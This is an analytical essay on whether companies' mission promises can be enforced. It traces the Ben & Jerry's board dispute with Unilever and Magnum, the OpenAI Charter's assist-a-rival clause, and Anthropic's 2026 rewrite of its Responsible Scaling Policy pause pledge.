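The best public record of a mission contract in court comes from the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. Unilever, the consumer goods group, bought the company through a subsidiary in 2000 and agreed to keep an independent board. Co-founder Ben Cohen filed a copy of the agreement in federal court with his *Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (2022).

The agreement created 11 board seats. Seven belonged to independent directors, known as Class I. Each year these directors chose the candidates for their seats, and Unilever had to elect those candidates. A company called Meadowbrook Lane named two more directors, Unilever named one, and the chief executive had the last seat. Unilever promised not to remove an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors asked for it in writing.

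The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and brand integrity. It could block a new product, advertisement or trademark licence that it reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand. The company was supposed to try to raise its agreed measures of social performance faster than its sales. But Unilever chose the chief executive after consulting a committee of the board, had the final say on the annual business plan, and controlled everything the agreement did not assign to the board.

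The arrangement lasted about two decades before a serious public dispute. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever then arranged to sell the brand's rights in Israel to a local businessman, and Ben & Jerry's sued to block the deal, as Fortune (2022) reported. A judge refused to halt the sale, and the two sides settled later in 2022.

The independent directors were back in court in 2024. They accused Unilever of censoring statements about Gaza and Donald Trump and of forcing out a chief executive who supported Ben & Jerry's activism. Stempel reports in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* that Unilever denied the censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

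Unilever spun off its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025. The new owner limited Ben & Jerry's independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which ended the terms of the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that six of the eight sitting directors had left by late January. The two who stayed had links to Magnum and Unilever.

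Magnum says the directors had become "ineligible" and that it acted within its rights, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026). The directors' side relies on the promise not to remove them, as quoted in Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026). The dispute matters to anyone drafting a similar contract because an owner who can decide which directors may stand for one-year terms can empty a board within a year without formally removing anybody.

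Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that Magnum has also accused Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct. She is suing for defamation. An owner needs some way to deal with a director who behaves badly. The agreement left this to Mittal's fellow directors, who might protect a colleague but had no commercial reason to silence her.

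Unilever promised the company's charitable foundation at least ten years of contributions, starting at $1.1 million a year, but after that it could stop if the foundation's work was no longer "reasonably acceptable to Unilever". Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* that the foundation joined the case after Magnum cut off its funding. Magnum said it remained committed to funding the foundation.

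On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He ruled that the independent directors and the foundation had no right to sue on the company's behalf. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026) quotes him as saying that the board's authority and the limits on its directors' power to sue were "in tension".

The founders' side had thought about enforcement in 2000. Food Online (2000) reported that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement. These were probably the Meadowbrook directors, since there were also two of them. If so, the contract gave seven people most of the responsibility for the mission and two others the right to defend it in court.

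The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules. They can also pursue a missed payment of $2.5 million and a promise of $2 million a year to support Palestinian almond farmers, both from the 2022 settlement. *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit* (Mishra, 2026) quotes a statement in which Magnum pointed out that the judge had not ruled on the merits of these claims. The promises to pay fixed sums have survived better than the promises about a mission.

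An AI safety laboratory that sells itself could copy the veto over products and improve on the other terms. The same directors should hold both the veto and an express right to sue, with money for lawyers set aside in advance. The contract should also bar the owner from changing who is eligible for the board, and should bind any later owner.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

Google, Microsoft and Unilever each had a contract that somebody could at least try to enforce. A policy that a company writes for itself usually has no other party to enforce it. One of the boldest is the OpenAI Charter's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a careful rival that shares OpenAI's values and is close to building AGI. The Charter leaves the details for later but suggests a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

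OpenAI itself judges whether a rival is careful enough, whether it has the right values, and what its chances of success are. Each judgement could cost OpenAI's shareholders a great deal of money, so its managers have strong reasons to find that the condition has not been met. The promise also assumes that one project will be clearly ahead. If two rivals are level with OpenAI, or each leads on different tasks, the Charter gives no way to choose between them.

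OpenAI has never announced that a rival has met the condition. Willison found that the Charter's text had not changed since at least March 2019. The unchanged text is weak evidence of commitment, because OpenAI alone judges whether the promise applies and so has no need to delete it.

Delaware's attorney general could object if OpenAI dropped its Charter promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, because she required the company to follow the Charter's principles. A court seems much less likely to order OpenAI to hand its researchers and computers to a competitor. Antitrust law also restricts agreements between rivals to stop competing.

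### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's promise was more specific and applied to its own models. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards that Anthropic had to have in place before its models became capable enough to need them. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the pledge to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fell behind.

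The policy was influential. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, counts 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks, and says that laws in California, New York and the European Union built on these frameworks. Anthropic says the policy also pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with biological weapons. It put these filters into use with its third-level safeguards in May 2025.

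The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new terms come from version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must stop | When a model needs safeguards that are not ready | When it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and its rivals meet one of two conditions |
| First condition | None | No rival will soon have such a model. Anthropic delays until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
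| Second condition | None | All rivals with such models can make strong safety arguments. Anthropic delays until it at least matches them |
| Other safety goals | Required safeguards, with the higher levels mostly undefined | A public roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |

A model is "highly capable" if it could speed up AI research so much that two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace would take one. A model below that level doesn't trigger either promise to delay, even if it could help experts make new biological weapons. Anthropic says it would protect such a model at least as strongly as its current models.

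The two conditions also leave out the case that safety funders worry about most. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are about to build highly capable models, and one rival is reckless. The policy doesn't require a delay, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all of its rivals are careful. The old wording would have required Anthropic to pause if its own safeguards were not ready.

From October 2024, a footnote to the old pledge allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer had already passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, as long as Anthropic publicly acknowledged the risk. Version 3.0 made this exception the general rule.

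Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, so crossing one did not persuade governments or other companies to act. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. Third, some of the safeguards at higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a study by RAND, the policy research institute, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

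These reasons rested on the argument that if one developer pauses while less careful ones continue, the less careful ones set the pace and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

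Critics answer that Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge, and that a promise to pause is only worth having when pausing would hurt the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi says the rewrite abandoned many earlier commitments. He notes that one of the rewrite's main advocates was Holden Karnofsky, who once held the OpenAI board seat that came with Open Philanthropy's grant. Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the specific commitments, thinks they were a mistake, but employees and policymakers may have relied on them.

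Nathan Calvin, who works for the advocacy group Encode, later listed the rewrite among signs that Anthropic had drifted from its aims. Dario Amodei defended the rewrite as necessary flexibility in a reply that Zvi reprints, and pointed to sacrifices the company had made that no rule required. Anthropic had models of its powerful Mythos class in February 2026 but held back general release until June, while selected partners used them to strengthen their cyber defences. Amodei thinks the delay gave up much of a several-month lead.

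That delay is good evidence that Anthropic can be cautious without a binding pledge. It is weaker evidence of what the company would do without a lead. It also applied only to release, while the old pledge covered training as well.

Anthropic's argument about careless rivals is also serious, and a pause by one company might well have achieved little. But Anthropic could have kept the pledge and asked the trust for permission to depart from it in a particular case. Outsiders would then have known that somebody other than the managers had weighed the danger against the drawbacks of pausing.

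Version 3.0 does contain a limited check of this sort. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by comparing its risks with its rivals', both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. According to Anthropic (2026), an April update let the trust request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers. The same month, the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks best. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has the appendix on competitors.

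None of this gives the trust a veto over the policy itself. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. When the board approved the February rewrite, the trust had not yet elected a majority of the board's members.
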